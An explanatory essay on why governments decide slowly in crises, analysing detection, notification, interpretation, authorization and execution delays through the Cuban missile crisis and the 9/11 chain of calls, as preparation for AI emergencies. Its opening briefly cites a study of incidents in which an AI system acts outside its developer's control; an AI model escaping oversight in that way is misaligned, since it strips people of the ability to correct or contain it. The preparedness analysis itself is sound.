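# Why governments decide slowly in a crisis, and which delays could be removed before an AI emergency

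## What counts as delay in a government decision, and where it arises

Decision delay in government is the time from the first available sign of a crisis to the moment an effective measure takes hold. Scholars of foreign policy began to analyse crisis decisions in the 1960s, and public-health agencies now time each stage of their responses to outbreaks. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined incidents in which an AI system acts outside the control of its developer and of any authority. It found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, officials would have to decide whether an incident was an emergency while it was already under way.

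The political scientist Charles Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), defined a crisis more narrowly than everyday speech does, as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Each of these is a matter of degree, so Hermann drew them as the three dimensions of a cube and asked how officials would decide at each of its eight corners.

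Two of the other corners matter for delay. At one, the threat is high and the time short, but officials have seen it coming. Hermann expected them to decide faster than in a true crisis, because they would already have a plan. His example was the Berlin blockade of 1948. By early April, General Clay had sent Washington a proposal for an airlift; when the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for one to begin the next day. At the other corner, the threat looks low, the time looks ample and the event is unexpected. Offices then discuss the matter, but none commits itself. The early signs of a crisis can easily look like this, which would explain how days go by before anyone treats them as urgent.

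Hermann illustrated these hypotheses, but he did not test them. *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, by Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton, later provided some support. Across 81 cases, the urgency and surprise that policymakers perceived helped shape how they decided.

### The six stages of a decision

A crisis decision has six stages: detection, notification, interpretation, authorization, execution and reversal. An invented example illustrates each stage. A solvent leaks into a river above a city's water intake, and a sensor registers it in the middle of the night, at hour 0.

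| Stage | What happens | In the example | Clock (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the sign | A technician reads the sensor log at the change of shift | 0–3 |
| Notification | The warning reaches an office responsible for acting | The waterworks calls the county, and the county calls the health ministry | 3–5 |
| Interpretation | Officials work out what is happening and what could help | A laboratory identifies the solvent (6 hours) while engineers calculate how the river will carry it (4 hours) | 5–11 |
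| Authorization | Someone with the legal power approves a measure | Lawyers find the statute that permits closing the intake (3 hours), then the minister signs (2 hours) | 11–16 |
| Execution | People carry out the measure until it takes hold | Crews close the intake and switch the city to a reserve supply | 16–20 |
| Reversal | The government lifts or undoes the measure | Crews flush the pipes and reopen the intake | after 20 |

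The decision delay is 20 hours, counted from the sensor reading because the sign was available for three hours before the technician looked at it. Reversal is not counted in the 20 hours, but it affects the earlier stages, because a minister who knows that the city can reopen the intake by evening needs less certainty before closing it.

Public-health officials use a coarser division. Under the "7-1-7" target, a health system should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day of detection, and complete a set of early responses within another seven days. These dates can be compared only if they are strictly defined. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) dated the emergence of a non-endemic disease from when the first linked patient developed symptoms, detection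 from when the disease was first recorded in any system, and notification from when it was first reported to an authority responsible for action.

In 41 outbreaks in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, the median time was 6 days for detection, less than one day for notification and 8 days for response. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of 58 events in Cambodia, reports medians of 6 days, less than one day and 1 day for the same stages. Median detection time was the same in both sets, but median response time differed eightfold, which a single figure for total delay would not show.

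Somani and colleagues likewise use three parts for an AI incident: detection, escalation and containment. The finer division is useful in practice because it separates interpretation from authorization. A ministry needs evidence if it does not know what is happening, but it needs a law or a signature if it knows and is not authorized to act.

### The critical path

How much a faster stage is worth depends on its place in the sequence. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, worked this out for large engineering projects. They drew a project as a network of jobs, each of which can begin only when the jobs before it are complete. If y(i,j) is the length of the job that leads from event i to event j, the earliest time at which event j can occur is

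t(j) = max [t(i) + y(i,j)],

where the maximum runs over all the jobs that end at j. Jobs in sequence therefore add up, and jobs in parallel take as long as the slowest of them. The longest chain from start to finish is the critical path, and a delay in any job on it delays the whole project by about as much. The other jobs have "float", an amount by which they can slip at no cost.

In the water example, the laboratory and the engineers both start at hour 5, so interpretation takes 6 hours rather than 10. The engineers finish two hours before the laboratory, which gives them two hours of float. If the city bought software that cut their calculation from four hours to one, the intake would still close at hour 20. If the laboratory halved its time from six hours to three, the total would fall by only two hours, to 18, because the engineers' four hours would then be the slowest part.

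The lawyers offer a better saving. If they begin at hour 5, alongside the laboratory, they finish long before it does, and the total falls to 17 hours. Had they found the statute a year earlier, the total would also be 17. Preparation in advance gains nothing over working in parallel when the parallel work fits inside a wait that has to happen anyway. (It may still be worth doing, since the lawyers might be hard to reach at night.)

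The same arithmetic applies to laws on AI incidents. The Future Society, a policy organisation, notes that California, New York and the European Union now require incident reporting, but adds that "reporting is not response". Notification is on the critical path, so faster reports save time, but at most the time that notification takes. In the example, an instant report would save two of the twenty hours.

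### Five sources of delay

**Routines.** A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a routine, fixed in advance, that sets out what an organization's members should do in a recognized type of situation. Large organizations cannot do without them. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1968) made routines one of his three explanations of government action. He compared them to the plays of a football team, whose eleven players can move together only because each already knows his part. But routines also make an organization's behaviour in particular instances look "unduly formalized, sluggish, and often inappropriate". They save time when the situation fits one of them. When leaders order something nobody has rehearsed, people have to adapt a routine or devise a new one, which mainly lengthens execution.

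**Interagency coordination.** Governments divide work among agencies, but most serious problems involve more than one, so agencies have to share what they know and agree on who does what. The best counts come from Thailand, where Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, reviewed 1,435 public-health events. Coordination accounted for 96 of the 234 bottlenecks that officials recorded in notification, more than any other cause. The Thai scheme has no separate stage for interpretation, so some of these bottlenecks may have arisen during interpretation instead. When each agency holds only part of the evidence, coordination mainly lengthens interpretation.

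An **escalation chain** is the sequence of people or offices through which a warning must pass to reach someone who can act on it. It mainly lengthens notification. Each recipient takes time to read the message, judge it and find the next person, and may decide that it is not worth passing on. In the outbreaks that Bochner and colleagues reviewed, 14 of the 32 obstacles to notification arose at the middle levels of government, such as districts, counties and provinces, compared with 9 in clinics and communities and 7 at the national level. Officials named these obstacles afterwards, and the counts do not measure how many hours each one added.

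**Legal authority.** Legal authority is the law that permits an official to take a measure, including the conditions it sets. It mainly lengthens authorization, because someone has to find the right power and show that its conditions hold. Kelley and Walker treated waiting for funds to be authorized as an ordinary job in the network, and it can be on the critical path. Law can also save time. Thai law requires a report within three hours for 13 dangerous diseases, including plague and Ebola. Officials reported about nine in ten dangerous or emerging disease events within a day, compared with 73 percent of all events. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the law, since a doctor who suspects Ebola would presumably hurry anyway. The three-hour rule cannot speed up detection, which met its target less often for dangerous or emerging disease events (71 percent) than for all events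 (85 percent).

**Veto players.** A veto player, a term from political science, is a person or body whose agreement is required before a policy can change. Veto players can also lengthen authorization, even when it is clear who has the power to act, because the people who share that power must first agree. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, points out that officials may disagree about means, timing or implementation as well as goals, so a cabinet that unanimously wants a measure can still lose a day deciding when to announce it. Having plenty of time can make agreement harder. Hermann expected that if officials had anticipated a serious threat and had ample time to consider it, more agencies would get involved, each committed to its own proposal, and the process would end in hard bargaining.

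### Removable and structural delay

A delay is removable if work done before the crisis can eliminate it without losing information, consent or a legal check that the decision needs at the time. It is structural if it remains after preparation because officials can obtain the necessary evidence, consent or judgement only during the crisis. To tell the two apart, an analyst can ask whether someone could have completed each step the week before the crisis, and what the decision would lack if they had.

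Hospitals face the same question when they treat a stroke patient. A drug can dissolve the clot, but it works less well with every passing minute. *Reducing in-hospital delay to 20 minutes in stroke thrombolysis* (Meretoja, Strbian and colleagues, 2012) followed a Helsinki hospital that changed its procedures from 1998 to 2011. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a 2026 review, describes about a dozen changes, most of which moved a step earlier, ran steps in parallel or dropped a wait that did not affect the treatment. The ambulance crew phones ahead, and the neurologist is in the emergency department before the patient arrives. Staff also keep the scanner free, because the time patients once spent waiting for it was removable delay.

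Doctors must still examine the patient after arrival, because some patients have conditions that make the drug dangerous. In an editorial on the Helsinki results, quoted by the medical news site MDedge, Eric Smith and Rüdiger von Kummer praised the speed but warned that hospitals must reserve enough time for accurate evaluation. That time is structural delay. Practice can shorten it. *Reducing door-to-needle times in stroke thrombolysis to 13 min through protocol revision* (Ajmi, Advani and colleagues, 2019) reports 13 minutes from arrival to treatment at a Norwegian hospital that revised its protocol and trained its staff with simulations. But a hospital that eliminated the examination would be giving the drug without knowing whether it was safe for the patient.

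A single stage often contains both removable and structural delay. Chatham House, the British policy institute, argues that improvising everything in an AI crisis would probably take too long and that states should have draft commitments ready. It concedes that their use would still depend on political will at the time. Preparing drafts in advance would remove the delay caused by drafting but not the structural delay of getting states to consent, although a record of the negotiations might not show the two separately.

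A long delay is also not necessarily bad. Hermann thought that decisions in a true crisis, with little information and little time, tend toward under- or over-reaction. A government that decides fast can act on a false alarm, when no action was warranted, whereas a slow decision can reflect useful deliberation. In Thailand, the dangerous-disease reports that missed the one-day target included 19 suspected cases of Middle East respiratory syndrome, all of which tested negative. The lateness of those reports did no harm, though nobody could have known that at the time.

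### What cases can show

Delay shows up in dated records such as logs, minutes, orders and call times. Interviews and organization charts show how a decision should run, but only the record of an actual event can show that a warning sat on someone's desk for six hours. This is the reason to study cases, although doing so has its own problems.

Hermann complained in 1969 that writers on crises produced detailed histories that were each built differently and so could not be compared. Dividing every case into the same stages and timing them the same way answers much of that objection, but it does not remove selection bias. Cases become famous because something went wrong, or nearly did, and a warning that someone handled in twenty minutes seldom leads to an inquiry. Famous cases can show how a delay arises, but they are a poor guide to how common or how long delays usually are. They may not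 even suit the theory that made them famous. Hoyt argues that the Cuban missile crisis was a poor test of Allison's account of bargaining because President Kennedy in the end decided alone.

Broader records reduce selection bias somewhat. Officials chose the 41 outbreaks in five countries partly because the data existed, and 27 percent of those outbreaks met all three targets. Thailand set out to time every event that met its national criteria, and 50 percent met all three targets. The countries differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of selection. Even in Thailand, only 58 percent of the events had a complete set of dates, and offices that acted late may also have kept worse records, so the events with missing dates may have been slower.

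Hindsight also distorts the starting point. The first available sign is easy to pick out once everyone knows what it meant, but at the time it appeared among many others that came to nothing. A historian who measures delay from that sign will find more of it than the people involved could reasonably have avoided.

Exercises can provide evidence about events that have not yet happened. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. An exercise can expose a missing telephone number or an unclear legal power. It is weaker evidence of how long a real decision would take, because the organizers set the timetable and the participants will not have to answer for the decision.

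## Routines and rival agencies in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly installed nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of Washington and New York. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later withdrew the missiles. Most accounts begin on the morning of 16 October, when Kennedy learned of the missiles.

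The delay began earlier, when recognizable missile equipment reached the area of San Cristóbal, west of Havana, on 17 or 18 September. According to *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005), officials later settled on that as the earliest date a U-2 could have found evidence. The table counts the delay from the 18th.

| Date | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 September | Senior officials limit U-2 flights over Cuba, and Kennedy approves | before the count |
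| 18 September | Missile equipment is at San Cristóbal | 0 |
| 4 October | The head of the CIA demands fuller coverage | 16 |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves one flight over western Cuba | 21 |
| 14 October | The U-2 photographs San Cristóbal | 26 |
| 15 October | Photo interpreters identify the missiles | 27 |
| 16 October | Kennedy hears the news | 28 |
| 18 October | Kennedy tentatively chooses a blockade | 30 |
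| 22 October | Kennedy announces the blockade | 34 |
| 24 October | The blockade takes effect | 36 |

Detection took 27 of the 36 days. The famous week of argument in the White House accounts for most of the rest.

### Allison's three models

Allison gave three explanations for why the United States answered the missiles with a blockade, each based on a different picture of government. He compared foreign policy to a chess game that a spectator can follow only on a screen. The spectator would assume that one player was moving the pieces according to a plan. After several games, he might instead suspect that a loose alliance of organizations was playing, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or that a group of players with different aims was bargaining over the moves.

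The rational-actor model, which Allison called the "rational policy" model in 1968, treats a nation as a single player with one set of goals. The nation lists its options, estimates the consequences of each and picks the best. Kennedy's government considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missile sites and a blockade. According to the model, it chose the blockade because this showed resolve and left the next move to Khrushchev. A government that decided this way would be slow only if it had good reason to wait.

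The organizational-process model treats a government as a set of departments rather than a single player. Each department acts on its own part of a problem, and somebody has to put the parts together. Departments also have conflicting goals. Drawing on studies of business firms, Allison argued that they handle these conflicts by attending to the goals in sequence, with one unit dealing with today's problem according to the goals it cares about and another unit doing the same with tomorrow's.

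Leaders can choose among an organization's few rehearsed routines, but they can't substantially change one during a crisis. If none fits, the staff look for an answer close to what they already do. Allison's rule of thumb was that the best predictor of what an organization will do next is what it is doing now.

One of his examples shows how this can waste a warning. American forces in the Philippines had nine hours' notice before the Japanese attacked in December 1941. General MacArthur had already ordered the heavy bombers to a safer airfield, but the move was unfinished, and the Army had continued the familiar work of reinforcing the island.

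The bureaucratic-politics model focuses on individual officials. Each sees the problem from his own post, answers to his own department and has some power, but not enough to prevail alone. Bargaining causes delay because officials have to build a coalition while dealing with hundreds of other issues. They also have to agree on which office will carry out the decision. This can be harder than agreeing on what to do, because the choice of office affects each agency's standing long after the crisis.

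### How Washington came to look less closely

In the spring and summer of 1962, U-2s normally flew over all of Cuba twice a month. On 29 August one photographed a launch site for the SA-2, the type of anti-aircraft missile that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. The next day another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace for nine minutes. On 9 September the Chinese shot down a third, whose pilot was based in Taiwan.

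Allison wrote that the interagency committee in charge of U-2 flights met, weighed the risks and kept the planes away from western Cuba. Holland used records that the government declassified much later, which show that the decision came from higher up. On the morning of 10 September, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, gave the committee's chairman half an hour to answer three questions, including how much intelligence would suffer if the planes kept to the edges of the island and whether anyone planning the flights might want to provoke an incident.

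That evening Bundy and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, met the intelligence officials. Rusk feared that losing a plane would lead to demands at home for an invasion and to condemnation abroad. He proposed replacing one long flight with four short ones, two over international waters and two over small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The experts stopped arguing once officials of that rank began to draw flight paths. Kennedy approved the schedule the next morning. The government had decided in about a day to look less closely at Cuba, and it took four weeks to reverse even part of that decision.

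Weather made the gap longer, and so did two rules. Permission to fly was so hard to get that the CIA, unwilling to waste it, called off any flight if the forecast showed more than 25 percent cloud. Kennedy also insisted that the agency complete the approved flights before it asked for new ones. Four flights therefore needed four clear days in the hurricane season, and the last did not take place until 7 October. The government could have reduced the number of clear days it needed by changing these rules.

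Reports from people in Cuba reached headquarters slowly. A CIA agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September, but his report did not reach headquarters until the 21st. Two days before it arrived, the heads of the intelligence agencies had approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not place offensive missiles in Cuba. Refugees' stories took about two weeks to process because staff had to compare each with many others. Few were worth much. The CIA's file of missile reports for 1959 was five inches thick, although the Soviet Union had not yet sent Cuba any arms. Allison thought these delays were reasonable, since sending messages faster would have endangered agents and processing refugee reports faster would probably not have been worthwhile.

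One warning did not have to pass up a chain, because Senator Kenneth Keating, a Republican, made it publicly. He said on 31 August that there might be Soviet rocket installations in Cuba. War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* recounts that he later refused to give the CIA's director any details, and that many in Kennedy's cabinet were more inclined to dismiss the idea because his claims were partisan.

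### The ten days in October

John McCone, the director of central intelligence, had suspected since August that missiles were coming, but he spent most of September on his honeymoon in France, returning on the 24th. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, he demanded flights over the whole island but got only one shortened flight over its western end.

Allison counted ten days between the decision on 4 October to photograph western Cuba and the flight on 14 October, and he blamed the agencies for the delay. The State Department pressed for a less risky method, such as drones. The Defense Department argued that if a plane was now more likely to be shot down, the pilot should be an Air Force officer in uniform. The CIA replied that this was intelligence work and that its own U-2s were better equipped to evade anti-aircraft missiles. The Air Force won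 the dispute on 9 October.

Even Allison was unsure what happened next. He reported speculation that an Air Force pilot had tried the flight that day in an Air Force plane and lost engine power. According to this account, the agencies then argued again, and Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes.

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), the political scientist Stephen Krasner blamed the agencies for only the first five of the same ten days. But Holland's records show that on 4 October nobody had yet decided to fly. A meeting that day, chaired by the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, agreed in principle that restrictions should not keep the government from reasonable knowledge of what was in Cuba. However, the State Department obtained a further study of how to watch the island, due on 9 October, and the decision to fly came only on that day.

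| Period | Allison | Krasner | Holland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 October | State presses for alternatives while the CIA and the Air Force dispute who flies | Agency dispute | No decision to fly yet, because State has won a study |
| 9–14 October | Possible engine failure, a second dispute, then training | Engine failure and bad weather | Bad forecasts and pilot training |

If Holland is right, diplomatic caution explains the first five days better than the quarrel over pilots does. The quarrel could still have delayed the flight afterwards, because the Air Force pilot needed training on the CIA's plane. But the training overlapped with bad weather, and if clouds would have grounded the plane until 14 October anyway, the training delayed nothing. Holland does not time the two separately, so the choice of pilot may have added anything from no days to five. He also gives a more practical reason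 than rivalry for that choice: officials thought that if the plane came down, a cover story about a regular Air Force pilot would be slightly easier to believe.

This delay could have been removed, because the CIA and the Air Force had long disputed control of U-2 operations, and officials could have settled the matter and trained the pilots in the spring. It is harder to say whether the delay caused by the State Department's caution could have been removed. The danger was real, since a CIA officer put the odds of losing a plane at one in six, and an anti-aircraft missile did bring down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October. But officials who doubted that the missiles existed saw little reason to risk a plane, even though only a flight could prove them wrong.

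Distrust between agencies also affected how officials passed on the evidence. In late September CIA officers matched a report of secret work near San Cristóbal with two refugees' sightings of large missiles. One of the officers, Sam Halpern, told Holland in 2003 that he had feared the White House would discount a request from the CIA alone. The officers therefore briefed Colonel John Wright of the Defense Intelligence Agency and asked him to send the request up his own chain of command. Allison had credited Wright with working out the significance of the site himself. Halpern was speaking four decades later about events in which his own agency had an interest, but his account would explain why the paperwork credits Wright.

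No one had issued a written ban on flights over western Cuba, but after 10 September the CIA stopped asking for flights that it expected its superiors to refuse. At the meeting on 4 October officials argued heatedly about whether any restriction existed, and Bundy could later maintain that Kennedy had authorized every flight anyone requested. An anticipated refusal leaves no dated record, so a timeline built from documents will tend to omit it.

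### The week of argument

Once the film was on the ground, it was analyzed quickly. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's history *Cuban Missile Crisis* records that eight cans of it reached the photo interpreters just before 10 a.m. on 15 October. By about 4 p.m. they had identified medium-range missiles. They did this work routinely and could begin without asking for instructions.

Bundy told Kennedy at about nine the next morning, and Kennedy assembled some fifteen advisers, known as the ExCom. Like Kennedy, most of them initially liked an air strike limited to the missile sites. On Wednesday he kept a campaign engagement in Connecticut so that the Soviets would not suspect anything. While he was away, Robert Kennedy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and presidential aide Theodore Sorensen united in support of a blockade.

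Kennedy tentatively chose the blockade on Thursday evening, less than three days after he learned of the missiles, but he didn't announce it for another four days. On Friday the supporters of a strike reopened the argument, and Kennedy told his brother and Sorensen to pull the group together, because dissension would plague whatever he decided. He could legally have ordered a blockade without the group's agreement, but he spent part of the four days getting it, and the rest went to preparing the announcement and the ships.

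Historians and participants often credit the week with preventing an air strike. Kennedy thought the timing had mattered, and said that if events had unfolded differently, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did." The claim has some support, since the group first preferred a strike and the final decision was against one. But it depends heavily on what participants chose to tell. Allison, working from their memoirs and journalists' accounts, reported that Kennedy refused to trade away American missiles in Turkey in the middle of the crisis. In fact, Kennedy secretly promised to remove them, and the officials who knew kept this from the public for nearly three decades.

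It is also doubtful that the extra days helped by producing better information. The Air Force had classed the missiles as "mobile". Partly for that reason, it told Kennedy that a limited strike could not guarantee success, and it planned a much larger attack, with as many as 500 sorties. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. They concluded that a limited strike was feasible, so an option that had been ruled out in the first week, partly because of a mistake, went back on the list.

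Krasner doubted that the Air Force's mistaken estimate made much difference. Robert Kennedy objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds, comparing it to Pearl Harbor, and a better estimate would not have changed his mind. The president could also order a strike if a blockade failed, but he could not undo a strike. These reasons would have held whatever the Air Force said, so during the week, people President Kennedy trusted seem to have been talking him out of his first reaction more than investigating.

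Other facts that the ExCom didn't know make a strike look even more dangerous than it did at the time. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* describes short-range FROG missiles that could have destroyed an invading American force. Kennedy also asked repeatedly where the warheads for the medium-range missiles were, and the CIA never gave him a definite answer. A strike that led to an invasion could therefore have gone very badly. This supports the decision against a strike, but it can't show that deliberation revealed the danger, because those questions were still open when the week ended.

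There was time for all this only because the missiles were not yet ready. By 20 October the CIA estimated that the most advanced site could be fully operational. Holland argues that if the U-2 had found the missiles a week or ten days later, the first report to Kennedy would have included a judgement that some were ready to launch. The historian Raymond Garthoff has replied to complaints about the photo gap that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would not have changed Kennedy's situation. That may be so, but it does not address the danger of a later discovery, since each day lost before the photographs was one the ExCom might have needed afterwards.

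The missile crisis does not show that deliberation reliably produces caution. The ExCom met in secret, the Soviets did not know that the missiles had been discovered, and Kennedy had time to wait. We also don't know what a strike would have led to, because Kennedy did not order one.

### A plan that ran ahead of the president

The blockade took effect 39 hours after Kennedy's speech. Some of the delay was deliberate, because he waited for the Organization of American States to approve the blockade. The Navy could move quickly because it already had a detailed plan among its standard operating procedures, and it had begun the first stage before Kennedy went on television.

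Kennedy wanted the blockade to work slowly. On Tuesday the British ambassador suggested stopping ships closer to Cuba, which would give Khrushchev more time to think. Kennedy agreed, and according to the memoirs he overrode the Navy's protests. Allison suspected that the Navy never moved the line. He worked backwards from where an American destroyer stopped the freighter *Marcula* on 26 October, and concluded that the destroyer must have started from the original arc, 500 miles out. He admitted that this reconstruction was partly speculative.

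McNamara, who had similar worries, went to the Navy's command room and asked Admiral George Anderson what he would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions about his cargo. Anderson waved the manual of Navy regulations at him and said the answer was in there. The Navy could act so fast because it considered the matter settled long ago. McNamara objected that the people who settled it had not been thinking about this crisis. Krasner adds that the Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to the surface while Kennedy and his advisers did not know it had made contact with Soviet vessels.

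Preparation that saves time can also take a decision away from the person who is supposed to make it. The Navy's plan was faster to carry out because it fixed many choices in advance, including some that Kennedy wanted to make himself, hour by hour.

### Objections to Allison

Krasner mainly objected that Allison made presidents look weaker than they are. A president appoints the heads of the departments, decides whom to listen to and can overrule them all. Robert Kennedy sat in the ExCom even though his post gave him no claim to a place there. McNamara, who ran the Defense Department, argued against the use of force his generals wanted, which counts against a theory that predicts officials' views from their jobs. When the U-2 went down on 27 October, the ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base in Cuba, and President Kennedy vetoed the attack. Krasner held that agencies make policy on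 their own only where a president is not paying attention. He also thought Allison's view dangerous in a democracy because it lets leaders blame the bureaucracy for their own decisions.

The photo gap partly supports him. Bundy and Rusk proposed the limits on flights and Kennedy approved them, so the most damaging delay of the crisis did not come from an agency acting alone. But the episode is hardly evidence that presidential attention makes a government faster, because senior officials' attention slowed detection in September. It is also unclear how well Kennedy understood what he had approved. General Maxwell Taylor, a member of the ExCom, wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence agencies never made the president fully aware of the limits.

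Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing on how agencies carried out the blockade than on how Kennedy chose it. He also allowed that a president who is short of time may have to accept options from the bureaucracy that he could change if he had longer. Kennedy had six days to question the Air Force and still accepted a wrong estimate, and in a faster emergency, with only six hours, he would presumably have questioned less.

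Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, objected that the models themselves leave Allison's assumptions unclear. They sorted models of policymaking by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share the same goals, whether they are fully rational, and whether they have complete information. The organizational-process and bureaucratic-politics models can both fall into the same category, with many imperfectly rational people who have different goals and incomplete information. Bendor and Hammond also argued that several of Allison's key propositions about organizations are wrong on purely logical grounds.

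The ten-day delay in October shows why the overlap is a practical problem. Allison attributed the delay mainly to a dispute over jurisdiction when he applied the organizational-process model, but in his bureaucratic-politics account he said that members of the U-2 committee were reluctant to risk a plane. A government trying to prevent a similar delay would need to know which explanation was right, because a rule about who flies would settle a dispute over jurisdiction but wouldn't make officials less afraid of losing a plane.

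Bendor and Hammond also point out that coordination is difficult even for perfectly rational people who share the same goal. If each of them sees a different part of the situation through noisy signals, they still have to work out who should tell what to whom. In September 1962, agents' reports, refugees' stories and records of Soviet shipping came in by separate routes and at different speeds. Somebody would have had to combine this information even if the CIA and the Air Force had been on the best of terms.

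## The chain of calls on 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania while its passengers were trying to retake it. The American government had days to argue about the missiles in Cuba in 1962, but on this morning each plane crashed within 44 minutes of the first sign of trouble.

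Two agencies shared the defense of American airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran civilian air traffic control, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, had the fighter jets. The times of their calls come mainly from *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. Investigators pieced the chapter together from tapes, logs and interviews.

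### The protocol as written

The agencies had a protocol for hijackings, and it was a long escalation chain:

1. The pilot tells the air traffic controller, by radio or by setting the plane's transponder (the device that broadcasts its identity and altitude) to the code 7500.
2. The controller tells a supervisor, who tells managers, who pass the news up to FAA headquarters in Washington.
3. The hijack coordinator at headquarters, who is the head of civil aviation security or a stand-in, asks the Pentagon's National Military Command Center for an escort aircraft.
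4. The Pentagon center asks the Office of the Secretary of Defense for approval.
5. The order goes down through NORAD's chain of command to one of its air-defense sectors, which sends up fighters.

Only the FAA's hijack coordinator could ask for military help, and the request needed approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. The plan was for fighters to follow five miles behind the airliner, watch it and report, but not to stop it.

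The planners assumed that a hijacked plane would be easy to find, that there would be time for a request to go up one chain and down another, and that the hijackers would want to land. If so, the delay from approvals would matter very little. Few people had reason to test these assumptions. In 2000 military planners rejected a proposal for an exercise to include a hijacked plane hitting the Pentagon. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later explained that the exercise was about Korea and the scenario did not fit it.

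### How the sector heard about each plane

NORAD's Northeast Air Defense Sector, in Rome, New York, was responsible for all four hijacked planes. It had four fighters on alert, two at Otis air base on Cape Cod and two at Langley in Virginia.

| Flight | First sign | Sector told | Crash | From sign to notice | From notice to crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:38 | 8:46:40 | 24 min | 9 min |
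| United 175 | 8:47 | 9:03 | 9:03:11 | 16 min | none |
| American 77 | 8:54 | 9:34 | 9:37:46 | 40 min | 4 min |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | 39 min | 4 min too late |

The first sign is the earliest event that controllers could have noticed, such as an unanswered radio call or a turn off course. For American 77, the sector learned only that the plane was missing. NORAD officials testified in 2003 that they heard about United 93 at 9:16, which would have given them 47 minutes before the crash, but the hijackers had not yet attacked by then.

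Nobody completed the protocol for any of these planes. All four notices came from regional control centers that dealt with the sector directly.

Of the 24 minutes for American 11, about 11 were spent interpreting what was happening and 13 notifying others. When the pilots stopped answering, the controller in Boston followed the routine for a plane with a broken radio. Just before 8:25 he heard a hijacker warn the passengers not to move, and he realized the plane had been hijacked. Boston Center told the FAA's national Command Center, in Herndon, Virginia, at 8:28, and the Command Center told FAA headquarters at 8:32. Headquarters began to follow the protocol but did not call the Pentagon.

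At 8:34 Boston bypassed the usual chain of calls to seek military help. It tried to contact an alert base in Atlantic City, unaware that the military had closed it, and reached the sector at 8:38. The sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, sent the Otis pilots to their planes and phoned his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, who recalled telling him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." The fighters were in the air at 8:53, six minutes after the crash, but had no target.

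The New York controller responsible for United 175 was also tracking American 11. The controller was still searching for American 11 and did not notice for about four minutes that United 175's transponder code had changed. At about 8:55 a manager tried to warn the FAA's regional managers of an apparent second hijacking, but they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed.

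In Indianapolis, controllers knew nothing about the other hijackings. When American 77 disappeared from their screens at 8:56, they concluded that it had crashed, and later they asked the Air Force to look for wreckage. Their report of the lost plane reached the regional office at 9:09 but did not reach headquarters until 9:24. Meanwhile, the plane had turned around and was flying toward Washington. The sector launched the Langley fighters at 9:24 because of a mistaken FAA report that American 11 was still in the air. Ten minutes later, it phoned the FAA's Washington center about American 11 and learned, by chance, that American 77 was missing.

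United 93 is the clearest case of time lost to the chain of calls. Cleveland's controllers heard sounds of a struggle at 9:28 and a bomb threat at 9:32, and headquarters knew by 9:34. At about 9:36 Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base. Herndon replied that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 Herndon raised the question again, and someone at headquarters answered that "everybody just left the room." Headquarters never requested fighters. Cleveland's military liaison called the sector at 10:07.

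The Boston and Cleveland air traffic control centers worked under the same rules. Boston ignored them and reached the air defense sector in four minutes, while Cleveland asked for permission and the sector learned of the hijacking 31 minutes later.

Officials disagreed about who was supposed to contact the military. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Benedict Sliney, who ran operations at Herndon on 11 September, said he understood that the control center tracking a hijacked plane would notify the military. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, said headquarters was supposed to ask for help. Sliney believed the notifications had gone out promptly, so he had no reason to follow up on them.

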